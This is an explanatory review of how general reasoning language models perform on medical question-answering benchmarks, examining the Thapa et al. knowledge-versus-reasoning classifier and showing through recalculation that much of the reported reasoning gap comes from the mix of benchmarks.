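# General reasoning models and clinical question answering: transfer to medicine and the gap between knowledge and reasoning

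## The models, the tests and three meanings of transfer

General reasoning models are large language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their developers train them to do this mostly on mathematics, computer code and science, where a program can check the result. Researchers have tested them on many thousands of medical questions, and they often match or beat models built for medicine. Several studies also report that the general models do worse on questions that require several steps of inference than on questions that only require recalling one fact.

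*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), which compares 61 language models on 30 medical tests, notes that clinicians already use such models through public chatbots and tools inside electronic health records. *HealthBench Professional* (OpenMFM, 2026), a set of teaching slides on an OpenAI paper, reports that millions of clinicians use ChatGPT each week.

### How developers make a general reasoning model

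Every such model starts with pretraining. The developer feeds it a huge amount of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment. The text usually includes journal abstracts, textbooks and health websites, so a "general" model has learned a great deal of medicine before the developer trains it to reason.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains further by imitating worked examples. For a reasoning model, each example pairs a problem with a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that lead to the answer.

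The stage that made the current models strong is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Take a problem with a known answer. The model generates a group of attempts, a program compares each final answer with the key, and each attempt earns a reward r of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then rates each attempt against the rest of its group:

advantage of attempt i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

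Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

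Mathematics and code suit this method because their answers are easy to check. Medicine suits it only partly, because a program can check a multiple-choice answer but has no single answer key for a treatment plan. Rewarding the final answer also gives full credit to a faulty chain of thought that happens to end on the right letter. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning models across the sciences, cites a medical diagnosis study in which a model reached 95% accuracy while 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect. This is a single study reported second-hand, but it is reason enough not to treat a correct answer as proof of correct reasoning.

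Developers can skip much of this work through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Many medical reasoning models are derived from general models this way. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning or Knowledge* that three widely used medical training sets (m23k, medical-o1 and MedReason) consist of reasoning distilled from general models. They also test several general models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

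Researchers in this field use the word "reasoning" loosely. An ordinary language model will also produce a chain of thought if the prompt asks for one, and Ferdinan and colleagues count such work alongside work on models trained to reason. A comparison of "reasoning" with "non-reasoning" may therefore reflect a difference in training or only a difference in prompts.

### Two kinds of medical competitor

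A medical specialist model is a language model that its developer has trained further on medical text, questions or reasoning examples. Such models include HuatuoGPT-o1, Google's MedGemma and Baichuan-M3, from the Chinese company Baichuan. They become outdated quickly, and Warner and colleagues tested only six, excluding the rest as severely outdated because they were built on old general models. A specialist model can therefore perform worse than a newer general model because it was built on an older one, even if its medical training improved it.

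Clinical AI assistants, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, are commercial products for clinicians that rely on retrieval. Typically, the software converts a clinician's question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and searches a library of guidelines and papers for passages with similar vectors. It adds the best matches to the prompt, and a language model uses them to write an answer with citations. Outsiders cannot see which language model a product uses or how its search ranks sources, so they can test only the product as a whole.

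The distinction between medical and general models is becoming less clear. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* (November 2026) announced healthcare plugins and better clinical answers for a version of the company's general chatbot sold to health organisations.

### Five tests

Most of the evidence comes from a few benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed scoring method. Four of the five most important here have one correct answer per question and are scored by the percentage answered correctly.

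Di Jin and colleagues built MedQA from practice material for the medical licensing examinations of the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Most studies use the English part, which consists largely of short patient stories, each followed by a question with four or five answer options. Thapa and colleagues give an example in which a 45-year-old mechanic becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbour's tractor. He has no history of asthma, is pale and sweating, has small pupils, and wheezes throughout both lungs. The examinee must choose the best treatment.

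MedMCQA, by Ankit Pal and colleagues, contains more than 190,000 four-option questions from Indian postgraduate entrance examinations. Many are one line long. In one of these, the candidate must choose which of four ultrasound findings is most strongly associated with an abnormal number of chromosomes.

PubMedQA is closer to a test of reading comprehension. Qiao Jin and colleagues took research papers whose titles are questions, such as whether statins given before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation afterwards, and removed the conclusion from each abstract. The model is given the rest of the abstract and must answer the title's question with yes, no or maybe.

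Yuxin Zuo and colleagues made MedXpertQA in 2025 because the older tests had become too easy. Its questions are at the level of specialist board examinations, and those in the text-only part have ten options, so guessing scores about 10%. The team also labelled each question as mainly reasoning or mainly knowledge, and later researchers used those labels to train automatic classifiers.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, does not test for a single right answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped write its 5,000 conversations in 49 languages. In one, a user has found an elderly neighbour unresponsive on the floor, with a slow, strong pulse, and asks what to do. Doctors wrote a marking scheme for each conversation, with positive points for things a good reply contains (here, above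 all, an instruction to call an ambulance) and negative points for errors. A second language model applies the scheme, and the score is the points earned as a share of the positive points available. HealthBench Hard is a difficult subset of 1,000 conversations, and HealthBench Consensus keeps only criteria on which several doctors agreed. HealthBench Professional, released in 2026, uses clinicians' own tasks, and at least three doctors reviewed each example.

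HealthBench scores from different publications are hard to compare because the marker can differ. The original marker was GPT-4.1. Warner and colleagues used GPT-5 mini instead because GPT-4.1 was slow and expensive. The version of HealthBench in Inspect Evals, a UK government code collection, uses GPT-4o mini by default.

Marking can distort multiple-choice scores too. In early runs, Warner and colleagues saw models lose marks for correct answers in the wrong format. Medically fine-tuned models used the wrong format more often than others, so a strict marking program makes them look worse than they are. The team wrote a more tolerant program.

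Contamination is harder to repair. It occurs when a model's training data contain the test questions or their answers, so a high score may reflect memory of the test. Thapa and colleagues found questions from MedXpertQA in the MedReason training set and questions from PubMedQA in the training data for a model called m1. They deleted the overlaps and retrained the models, but they searched only by identifiers and exact wording, which misses paraphrased questions. Nobody outside the large companies can run even that search on a commercial model's pretraining data.

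Saturation is the other general problem. When the best models all score near the top of a test, the remaining differences between them are due more to chance and errors in the answer key than to skill. Warner and colleagues judge that the older question-answering suites are mostly saturated. Across all the models they tested, including very small ones, the mean score was 78% on MedQA, 66% on MedMCQA and 24% on MedXpertQA. Even their large open models averaged only about 29% on MedXpertQA. These averages understate what the best models can do, but they show which tests still have room to distinguish between models.

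### Knowing facts and reasoning clinically

The distinction between knowledge and reasoning comes from medical education, where researchers have argued about it for half a century. In the 1970s Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka observed physicians working on simulated cases. The physicians formed a few hypotheses within minutes, then looked for findings that would confirm or exclude them. Strong and weak diagnosticians followed much the same procedure, and success on one case predicted little about success on the next. They seemed to differ in how much they knew about the condition at hand.

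Later work described experts as storing that knowledge in illness scripts, which are compact mental summaries of who gets a disease, what goes wrong in the body, and which signs follow. For the mechanic, the relevant script is the one for organophosphate poisoning. Farm work brings contact with pesticides, the pesticide blocks an enzyme that breaks down a nerve transmitter, and the surplus transmitter causes small pupils, sweating and wheezing. The treatment is atropine, usually with pralidoxime.

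Dual-process theory, which the emergency physician Pat Croskerry applied to diagnosis, also distinguishes fast thinking from slow. Fast thinking matches the patient to a familiar pattern, while slow thinking works through the alternatives and can overrule a first impression. A toxicologist may recognise the mechanic's illness at a glance, but a student has to reject asthma, ask what could affect both the pupils and the lungs, and reach the diagnosis in four or five steps.

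Whether a question is knowledge-heavy (answerable by recalling a single fact) or reasoning-heavy (answerable only by combining findings) depends partly on who is answering. A model trained on thousands of poisoning cases may need no inference where a student needed several. The history also gives a reason to doubt whether general reasoning training helps in medicine. Practice at mathematics should add little if clinical skill is mostly organised knowledge of particular diseases, but if that skill also depends on a habit of checking first impressions, the habit might carry over.

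### Three meanings of transfer

Papers on this subject use "transfer" for three different things.

Score transfer means that a general model does well on medical questions. It is the easiest of the three to establish, by running the model on MedQA or HealthBench and comparing the result with that of a specialist model or a doctor. A high score does not show where the ability came from, because the pretraining data already contained so much medicine.

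Training transfer means that training on non-medical reasoning raises medical scores. To show this, researchers need to give the same medical test to two copies of a model, one with extra training in mathematics or code and one without. Comparing two commercial models cannot show it, because the developer will have changed the pretraining data, size and fine-tuning at once, and may have added medical examples.

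Transfer to care means that models with better scores lead clinicians and patients to make better decisions, or at least fewer harmful ones. Evidence of this has to come from people using the model. HealthBench is closer to practice than MedQA, but one language model still grades another's text, and nobody acts on the advice.

A model can show one kind of transfer without another. It could pass every examination by recalling facts, which would be score transfer without training transfer. It could also learn to reason better from training on mathematics and still mislead a patient who left out the important symptom.

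### The leading models in December 2026

The strongest general models on public sale are Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra, the subject of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. For earlier versions in both series, and for some rivals, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these scores on HealthBench Professional:

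| Model | Score, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 |

OpenAI later corrected a misconfigured run, and its system card now lists GPT-6 Astra's score as 64.7. The card also lists scores of 58.3 on the original HealthBench, 36.6 on the Hard subset and 95.5 on Consensus. OpenAI considers the original test close to a "noise ceiling" and recommends HealthBench Professional instead, because gains on that test have better predicted gains on its other, unpublished tests.

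A longer reply has more chances to satisfy a marking scheme, so on HealthBench Professional OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction lowers its score from 68.2 to 64.7. On the original HealthBench, adjusting for length moves GPT-6 Astra ahead of the older GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 leads by 58.4 to 56.9 before the adjustment and trails by 56.5 to 58.3 afterwards.

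OpenAI wrote this test and ran the competitors' models itself. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI used an answer from Opus 5 instead. Anthropic's results table, as copied by the software vendor Appwrite in *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, shows 66.0 for the better of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. That is about five points higher than OpenAI's figure. The difference is larger than GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5, so the ranking of the top models is uncertain.

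The health section of OpenAI's system card includes no multiple-choice examination. Its scores are evidence of score transfer, but they do not separate recall from inference. To compare the two, researchers have had to sort the examination questions themselves.

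## How questions are sorted into knowledge and reasoning

Thapa and colleagues sorted 12,609 questions from 11 benchmarks into knowledge-heavy and reasoning-heavy groups. Doctors would have needed a very long time to read them all, so the team trained a small language model to do the sorting. They wanted a practical division and did not expect a perfect one. They posted the work, *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, as a preprint in May 2025 and published the final version in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

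### Where the labels came from

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to assign each input to a category. Thapa and colleagues took the examples for their classifier from the text part of MedXpertQA, where 1,861 questions are labelled "reasoning" and 589 are labelled "understanding", which the team treats as knowledge. GPT-4o assigned these labels, although Thapa and colleagues describe them as expert labels. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) report in *MedXpertQA* that they considered using human experts before choosing the model.

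Zuo and colleagues gave GPT-4o each question with the correct answer and an expert's written explanation, and asked it to choose one of the two labels. They told it to judge how many reasoning steps the answer takes and how complicated those steps are, and to consider how much information the question contains. The last instruction pushes long questions towards the reasoning label, because a long patient history contains more information than a one-line question.

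Human experts later checked 490 of the text labels and found 28 (5.7%) wrong. Checking an existing label is probably easier than choosing one. The disagreement was much larger when Thapa and colleagues had people label questions from scratch.

Other researchers have adopted the same two labels without the same instructions. The labelling prompt for *MediQAl* (2025), a set of French medical examination questions, does not mention the amount of information or supply an explanation. "Reasoning" may therefore mean somewhat different things in different datasets.

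### From labels to a classifier

Thapa and colleagues started from PubMedBERT, a small model pretrained on biomedical papers. It has about 100 million parameters, far fewer than a typical chatbot. It can be trained to read a passage and produce a score for each category, but it does not write answers. The team set aside 100 MedXpertQA questions for validation and 100 for a final test, then trained the model on the rest in ten passes.

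For each question the trained classifier produces one score for reasoning, z_R, and one for knowledge, z_K. A standard formula turns them into a probability:

p(reasoning) = e^(z_R) / (e^(z_R) + e^(z_K))

A question counts as reasoning-heavy if this probability is at least 0.75, which requires z_R to exceed z_K by about 1.1. All other questions count as knowledge-heavy, including doubtful cases such as a question with a probability of 0.6, for which reasoning is the more likely label. The high threshold may be a sensible correction, since 76% of the labelled questions were reasoning questions and a classifier trained on them will tend to favour that label. But a different threshold would have produced different shares of reasoning-heavy and knowledge-heavy questions.

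The model card for the public version of the classifier (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes example code that gives the classifier the text of the question, cut off after 512 tokens (words or fragments of words). The code does not give it an explanation of the answer, although GPT-4o had one when it produced the labels.

### How well it agrees with people

To check the classifier, two medically trained co-authors labelled the 100 test questions themselves. Half of these had the reasoning label in MedXpertQA and half the knowledge label. The annotators worked from written definitions:

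- A reasoning-heavy question requires multi-step clinical reasoning, the combination of several findings, or a diagnostic interpretation that depends on intermediate inferences.
- A knowledge-heavy question can be answered by recalling one biomedical fact, association, mechanism or definition, with no intermediate steps.

They were also told to ignore the question's length, its apparent difficulty and the difficulty of the wrong options. Zuo and colleagues gave GPT-4o nearly the opposite instruction about length.

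The two annotators disagreed on 18 of the 100 questions and settled those by discussion. If each annotator used both labels equally often, they would agree half the time by chance, and 82% agreement would correspond to a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. That is respectable but leaves a lot of room for dispute about the labels.

Expert labels matched the MedXpertQA labels on 79% of the questions, and the classifier matched each set of labels on 81%. The preprint reports the same three figures but mentions only one expert, so the expert labels may be one person's judgement rather than the consensus of two.

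The team then took 100 questions from the other benchmarks, 50 from each of the classifier's two groups, and had medical experts label them without seeing the classifier's choice. Agreement was 85%. Thapa and colleagues also ran other sorting methods on both sets of 100 questions:

| Sorting method | MedXpertQA questions | Questions from other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT classifier | 81% | 85% |
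| DistilBERT, a small general model | 78% | 86% |
| Statistics on which words appear | 75% | 78% |
| Word count only | 72% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 56% |

With only 100 questions in each column, every figure has a margin of error of seven to ten points. The classifier's lead over DistilBERT could therefore be due to chance, and pretraining on medical papers may have added little.

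The large general models sorted the questions badly. GPT-4o's result is the most surprising, because GPT-4o had produced the MedXpertQA labels. It may sort much less reliably without the expert explanations that Zuo and colleagues gave it. Whatever the reason, asking a chatbot whether a question needs reasoning is not a good substitute for the classifier.

### How much of each benchmark is reasoning-heavy

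The classifier put 4,138 of the 12,609 questions (32.8%) across all 11 benchmarks in the reasoning-heavy group. The list below includes several tests not yet described. MedBullets is a platform for exam practice, MMLU and GPQA are general academic tests with some medical or biological questions, and HLE is *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very hard test across many subjects. The Lancet and NEJM sets come from those two medical journals.

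| Benchmark | Questions | Reasoning-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| MedBullets, four options | 308 | 97.7% |
| MedBullets, five options | 308 | 97.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 68.3% |
| MedQA (US part) | 1,273 | 65.4% |
| NEJM | 603 | 45.4% |
| Lancet | 412 | 31.8% |
| HLE (biomedical) | 147 | 21.8% |
| MMLU (health and biology) | 1,535 | 11.7% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 8.5% |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 4.2% |
| GPQA (medical) | 390 | 3.8% |
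| All | 12,609 | 32.8% |

Thapa and colleagues conclude that current tests largely measure factual recall. That is a fair description of this collection, but the 32.8% share of reasoning-heavy questions depends heavily on which datasets are included. MedMCQA supplies a third of all the questions and very few reasoning-heavy ones. Without it, the share would be 44.9%. The two MedBullets sets appear to be the same questions with a different number of options, since each has 308 questions, 301 of them reasoning-heavy. Counting them once would lower the share from 32.8% to 31.2%.

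The threshold and the classifier's mistakes both affect the counts in the MedXpertQA row. GPT-4o had labelled 1,861 of the MedXpertQA questions as reasoning, but the classifier put only 1,673 in the reasoning-heavy group, even though it had trained on most of them.

When Di Jin and colleagues introduced MedQA in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020), they separated questions about a single point of knowledge from questions built around a patient case. Only 2.0% of the American questions were about a single point, whereas the classifier puts 34.6% in the knowledge-heavy group. Both figures can be right, because Di Jin and colleagues sorted questions by whether they describe a patient, and many questions that do so still ask for a fact.

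PubMedQA fits the scheme worst. Warner and colleagues note that its makers intended it to require reasoning over research abstracts, especially the numbers in them, but the classifier labels 95.8% of it knowledge-heavy. Answering from a supplied abstract involves neither recalling a fact nor working through a patient's symptoms, so these questions fit neither category well.

### Right and wrong answers from the classifier

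Thapa and colleagues print several questions with both the expert's label and the classifier's. In one that both labeled reasoning-heavy, a 60-year-old woman has back pain after gardening. A herniated disc is unlikely because the pain does not spread and the tests for a trapped nerve are negative. Her age and the sudden onset make ankylosing spondylitis unlikely, since this inflammatory disease of the spine usually starts in young adults. Bone disease from kidney failure does not fit because her kidney function is close to normal. Her slightly high calcium may seem alarming, but she takes a diuretic that can raise it. The examinee can reach the diagnosis, an ordinary muscle strain, only by weighing several findings against each other.

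A question that both called knowledge-heavy asks which of five statements about naloxone, the drug that reverses opioid overdoses, is true. The correct one is about its chemical structure. Someone who knows the structure can answer at once. (Someone who does not could still get there by rejecting the other four statements, so even this question does not force anyone to rely on a single fact.)

The classifier mislabelled a question about a 47-year-old woman who has been thirsty and urinating often for three weeks. The question gives her medical history, smoking habits, vital signs, examination and six blood results, including a glucose level that points to diabetes. The last line asks for the best screening test for nephropathy, or kidney damage. The answer is the ratio of albumin to creatinine in the urine, and anyone who knows that can answer from the last line alone. The expert called it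 a knowledge question, but the classifier put it in the reasoning-heavy group, apparently because it looks like a diagnostic puzzle.

The classifier's label also has some merit here. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026), which used language models to look for patterns in questions of known difficulty, describes a chain from the patient's presentation to the diagnosis and then to a fact about the diagnosis. In many fairly easy questions, the diagnosis is obvious and the examinee only has to remember the fact. The kidney question is one of these. It has one step or two, depending on whether recognising obvious diabetes counts as a step, which the written definitions do not specify.

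The same study found that some one-step recall questions were harder than they looked because students seldom practise the fact being tested. Difficulty is therefore separate from the number of steps, and a low score on a group of questions does not by itself show that the problem is reasoning.

In other cases the expert's label is doubtful, so some of the classifier's recorded errors are probably not real errors. One question describes a man with a transplanted kidney whose magnesium level stays low despite supplements, and asks for the next step in his treatment. The expert called this knowledge-heavy, although it seems to require working out that one of his transplant drugs is making him lose magnesium and then choosing a remedy that is safe for the new kidney. Another question describes a study of French nuclear workers and asks which cancer was most common among them. The expert called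 that reasoning-heavy, but it seems to require recalling a fact.

### Do the labels measure thinking or length?

There is fairly strong evidence that a question's length is linked to its label. In the MedXpertQA training questions, those labelled reasoning average 115 words and those labelled knowledge average 64. On the balanced test set, where chance accuracy is 50%, sorting by word count alone is 72% accurate and the full classifier is 81% accurate. Word count alone therefore achieves about 70% of the classifier's improvement over chance.

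The reasoning a question requires may also make it longer. A question that asks someone to combine six findings has to state all six to be a fair test of clinical reasoning.

Some of the original labels clearly do not follow length. Zuo and colleagues print a long MedQA question that is labelled "understanding". It describes a baby who briefly turned blue and a study that a paediatrician then designs, and the test-taker has to identify the method the study used to control for confounding, which is matching. The classifier also does better than word count, so it must use something else in the text.

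The classifier could still be responding to format. Most MedBullets questions describe a patient and PubMedQA questions do not, and the two tests are at opposite ends of the table. With their abstracts included, PubMedQA questions are the longest of the text tests that Zuo and colleagues compare. If the classifier's input included the abstracts, it was not sorting by length alone and may have relied on the absence of a patient. If the input was only the one-line questions, they would have looked like simple recall.

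Thapa and colleagues accept that the classifier is imperfect and that experts themselves often cannot agree on where recall ends. Their reply is that even a noisy split reveals consistent differences in performance across families of models. A short calculation supports them up to a point. Suppose a model gets a share A_K of the true knowledge questions right and a share A_R of the true reasoning questions, and a fraction e of each group belongs in the other. Then:

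measured gap = (1 − 2e) × (A_K − A_R)

The rate of disagreement on the questions from other benchmarks was roughly 15%. If that share of each group were sorted wrongly at random, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7. Random sorting errors shrink a real gap but cannot create one.

These errors are probably not random. Suppose long patient stories tend to be labeled reasoning-heavy regardless of what is asked, and models do worse on them for another reason, such as misleading irrelevant details. A gap could then appear without any weakness in reasoning. Agreement across families of models does not rule this out, because all of them answered the same questions with the same labels. A better check would compare questions of equal length, or remove the history from questions like the one about kidney screening and see whether the scores change. Comparing the two groups within a single benchmark,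 where the questions at least share a style, partly addresses the problem.

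## How large the gap is and how much comes from the mix of questions

Every model that Thapa and colleagues tested was less accurate on the reasoning-heavy questions than on the knowledge-heavy ones. The table gives the scores of three general models and two small models specialized for medicine on the pooled questions from all 11 benchmarks.

| Model | Knowledge-heavy | Reasoning-heavy | Pooled gap |
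|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 77.0% | 68.9% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 75.3% | 64.3% | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 73.0% | 58.5% | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024), trained on m23k | 60.5% | 47.1% | 13.4 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (December 2024) | 56.9% | 44.8% | 12.1 |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. For the Llama model, the 95% confidence intervals are 59.4–61.5% for knowledge and 45.5–48.6% for reasoning.

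The gap was even larger on two sets of open-ended questions, where the model writes its own answer and GPT-4o grades it. BioASQ-QA consists mainly of factual questions about biomedical research, and MedCaseReasoning asks for diagnoses in published case reports. On the two sets combined, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B scored 57.4% on knowledge-heavy questions and 24.1% on reasoning-heavy ones. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 70.3% and 37.5%. Thapa and colleagues take this as evidence that the gap is not limited to multiple-choice tests.

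But nearly all the knowledge-heavy questions in that comparison come from BioASQ-QA, and nearly all the reasoning-heavy ones come from MedCaseReasoning. The comparison is therefore largely between two tests, and the second could be harder for many reasons. The 11 multiple-choice benchmarks have a milder form of the same problem.

### How one hard test can create a gap

MedXpertQA makes up 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions (1,673 of 4,138) but only 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones (777 of 8,471). Every model does badly on it. DeepSeek-R1 gets 36% of it right, compared with at least 70% on every other benchmark except *Humanity's Last Exam*. MedXpertQA therefore lowers the reasoning score much more than the knowledge score, regardless of whether its questions require reasoning or knowledge.

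A made-up example shows how far this can go. A student takes an easy examination and a hard one. On the easy one, the student gets 80% of the knowledge questions and 82% of the reasoning questions right. On the hard one, the scores are 40% and 42%. Suppose that 90% of all the knowledge questions come from the easy examination, but only 60% of the reasoning questions do. The pooled scores are then:

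knowledge: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76%

reasoning: 0.6 × 82 + 0.4 × 42 = 66%

The student is slightly better at reasoning in both examinations but appears ten points worse overall. This is Simpson's paradox, where a difference that holds within every group can reverse when the groups are combined in unequal proportions.

HuatuoGPT-o1-8B scores higher on reasoning-heavy questions than on knowledge-heavy ones, both within MedXpertQA (16.6% against 14.9%) and across the other ten benchmarks combined (64.0% against 61.1%). But when all eleven benchmarks are pooled, it scores lower on the reasoning-heavy questions (44.8% against 56.9%).

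The paper's supplementary results give a hint of this, because they separate MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA from the other eight tests. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B scored 69.6% on reasoning and 63.2% on knowledge on those three. On the other eight, which include MedXpertQA, it scored 34.3% on reasoning and 46.7% on knowledge.

### Comparing questions within each benchmark

The following calculation is not in the paper but uses figures from its supplementary tables, which list the number of questions of each kind in each benchmark and each model's accuracy on them. The published percentages are rounded, so the last digit of a result may be slightly off.

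Multiplying DeepSeek-R1's knowledge score on each benchmark by the number of questions, and adding up, gives 6,377 correct answers out of 8,471, or 75.3%. The same steps for reasoning give 2,661 out of 4,138, or 64.3%. Both match the published scores. Removing MedXpertQA takes away 291 correct answers to its 777 knowledge-heavy questions and 601 correct answers to its 1,673 reasoning-heavy ones. That leaves:

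knowledge: 6,086 / 7,694 = 79.1%

reasoning: 2,060 / 2,465 = 83.6%

The order reverses, and the model now scores 4.5 points higher on reasoning than on knowledge. The mix of questions is still uneven, so this doesn't show that the model reasons better than it recalls. MedMCQA now makes up half of the knowledge pool. MedQA, on which DeepSeek-R1 gets 90% right, makes up a third of the reasoning pool but only 6% of the knowledge pool.

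A fairer method is to find the gap inside each benchmark and then average the gaps, weighting each benchmark by its size. If K and R are the model's knowledge and reasoning scores on a benchmark with n questions, then:

mix-adjusted gap = sum over all benchmarks of (n / 12,609) × (K − R)

For DeepSeek-R1, the steps are:

| Benchmark | Knowledge-heavy | Reasoning-heavy | Gap | Gap × share of all questions |
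|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 93.2% of 440 | 88.7% of 833 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| MedMCQA | 79.1% of 3,826 | 79.0% of 357 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| PubMedQA | 76.4% of 958 | 90.5% of 42 | −14.1 | −1.12 |
| MMLU | 83.2% of 1,356 | 89.9% of 179 | −6.7 | −0.82 |
| MedBullets, four options | 85.7% of 7 | 83.7% of 301 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| MedBullets, five options | 85.7% of 7 | 79.4% of 301 | 6.3 | 0.15 |
| MedXpertQA | 37.5% of 777 | 35.9% of 1,673 | 1.6 | 0.31 |
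| HLE | 15.7% of 115 | 9.4% of 32 | 6.3 | 0.07 |
| GPQA | 72.5% of 375 | 6.7% of 15 | 65.8 | 2.04 |
| Lancet | 79.7% of 281 | 84.7% of 131 | −5.0 | −0.16 |
| NEJM | 79.9% of 329 | 85.8% of 274 | −5.9 | −0.28 |

The last column adds up to a mix-adjusted gap of about 0.7 points, compared with a pooled gap of 11.0. GPQA contributes 2.0 points because DeepSeek-R1 got only one of its 15 reasoning-heavy questions right. Without GPQA, the mix-adjusted gap is −1.3, slightly in favour of the reasoning-heavy questions. PubMedQA, which has only 42 reasoning-heavy questions, lowers the gap, and leaving out both benchmarks gives −0.2.

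Weighting each benchmark by its number of reasoning-heavy questions gives an adjusted gap of 1.5 points instead of 0.7. With these weights, the pooled gap splits exactly into 1.5 points from differences within benchmarks and 9.5 points from the mix of questions. Chance could easily move the adjusted gap by two or three points, so neither 0.7 nor 1.5 is clearly different from zero.

### Does the gap survive for other models?

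The table below shows the same calculation for the other four models. It also includes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, two small general reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Pooled gap | Knowledge and reasoning without MedXpertQA | Mix-adjusted gap | Mix-adjusted gap without GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 8.1 | 81.2%, 85.9% | 0.3 | −0.4 |
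| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.0 | 79.1%, 83.6% | 0.7 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 77.5%, 80.6% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on m23k | 13.4 | 64.6%, 65.9% | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 12.1 | 61.1%, 64.0% | −3.9 | −4.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.9 | 54.6%, 46.1% | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 19.5 | 45.3%, 30.3% | 5.8 | 5.4 |

(For o4-mini, the benchmark figures give pooled scores of 77.6% and 69.3%, slightly different from the published 77.0% and 68.9%.)

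When the mix of questions is equal, the gap disappears for the top three general models and both specialist medical models. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B does somewhat better on reasoning-heavy questions than on the rest.

The two small distilled models, by contrast, keep a gap of nearly six points after adjusting for the mix of questions. This gap is probably real, since chance accounts for about three points either way. Both models also do worse on reasoning when MedXpertQA is left out. Much of the remaining gap comes from MMLU, where the Qwen version scored 49.9% on knowledge-heavy questions and 23.5% on reasoning-heavy ones. A 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled in the same way has a mix-adjusted gap of −0.1. Some small general reasoning models therefore seem weaker on reasoning-heavy questions, but the pooled gap is a poor way to identify them because it is large for nearly every model.

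### Where a gap remains

Thapa and colleagues write in the caption to their benchmark results that the general models tend to do worse on reasoning across most tasks. With five general models and 11 benchmarks, the reasoning score is lower than the knowledge score in 34 of 55 comparisons. But 19 of those 34 come from four benchmarks that have fewer than 40 questions of one type, either knowledge or reasoning. In the seven larger benchmarks, the reasoning score is lower in only 15 of 35 comparisons.

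MedQA is the best evidence for a real gap in the larger models. It has hundreds of knowledge-heavy questions and hundreds of reasoning-heavy ones, all in the style of one licensing examination, and all five general models do worse on the reasoning-heavy questions. The gap is 7.3 points for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 4.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.7 for o4-mini. A few points can matter when scores are this high. DeepSeek-R1's error rate is about two-thirds higher on reasoning-heavy questions (11.3%) than on knowledge-heavy ones (6.8%). Random errors in sorting the questions may also hide part of the gap. If 15% were sorted wrongly, DeepSeek-R1's true gap would be about 6.4 points.

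The gap on MedQA differs between the specialist models. It is 7.5 points for the Llama model trained on m23k, even though that model's mix-adjusted gap across all the benchmarks is close to zero. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B has almost no gap on MedQA, scoring 71.1% on knowledge questions and 71.2% on reasoning questions.

DeepSeek-R1 also has a gap of two to six points on MedBullets, but this is very weak evidence. Each version of MedBullets has only seven knowledge-heavy questions, and the model got six of them right. One more mistake would have lowered its knowledge score by 14 points and reversed the gap.

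The gap on open-ended questions is harder to attribute to the mix of questions. Within BioASQ-QA alone, all six models with separate results scored 27 to 31 points lower on reasoning-heavy questions than on knowledge questions. Qwen3-235B, a large general model, scored 72.8% on knowledge and 45.4% on reasoning. Judging by the percentages, the reasoning-heavy group has only about 130 questions, but that is enough to rule out chance as the explanation for a gap this large.

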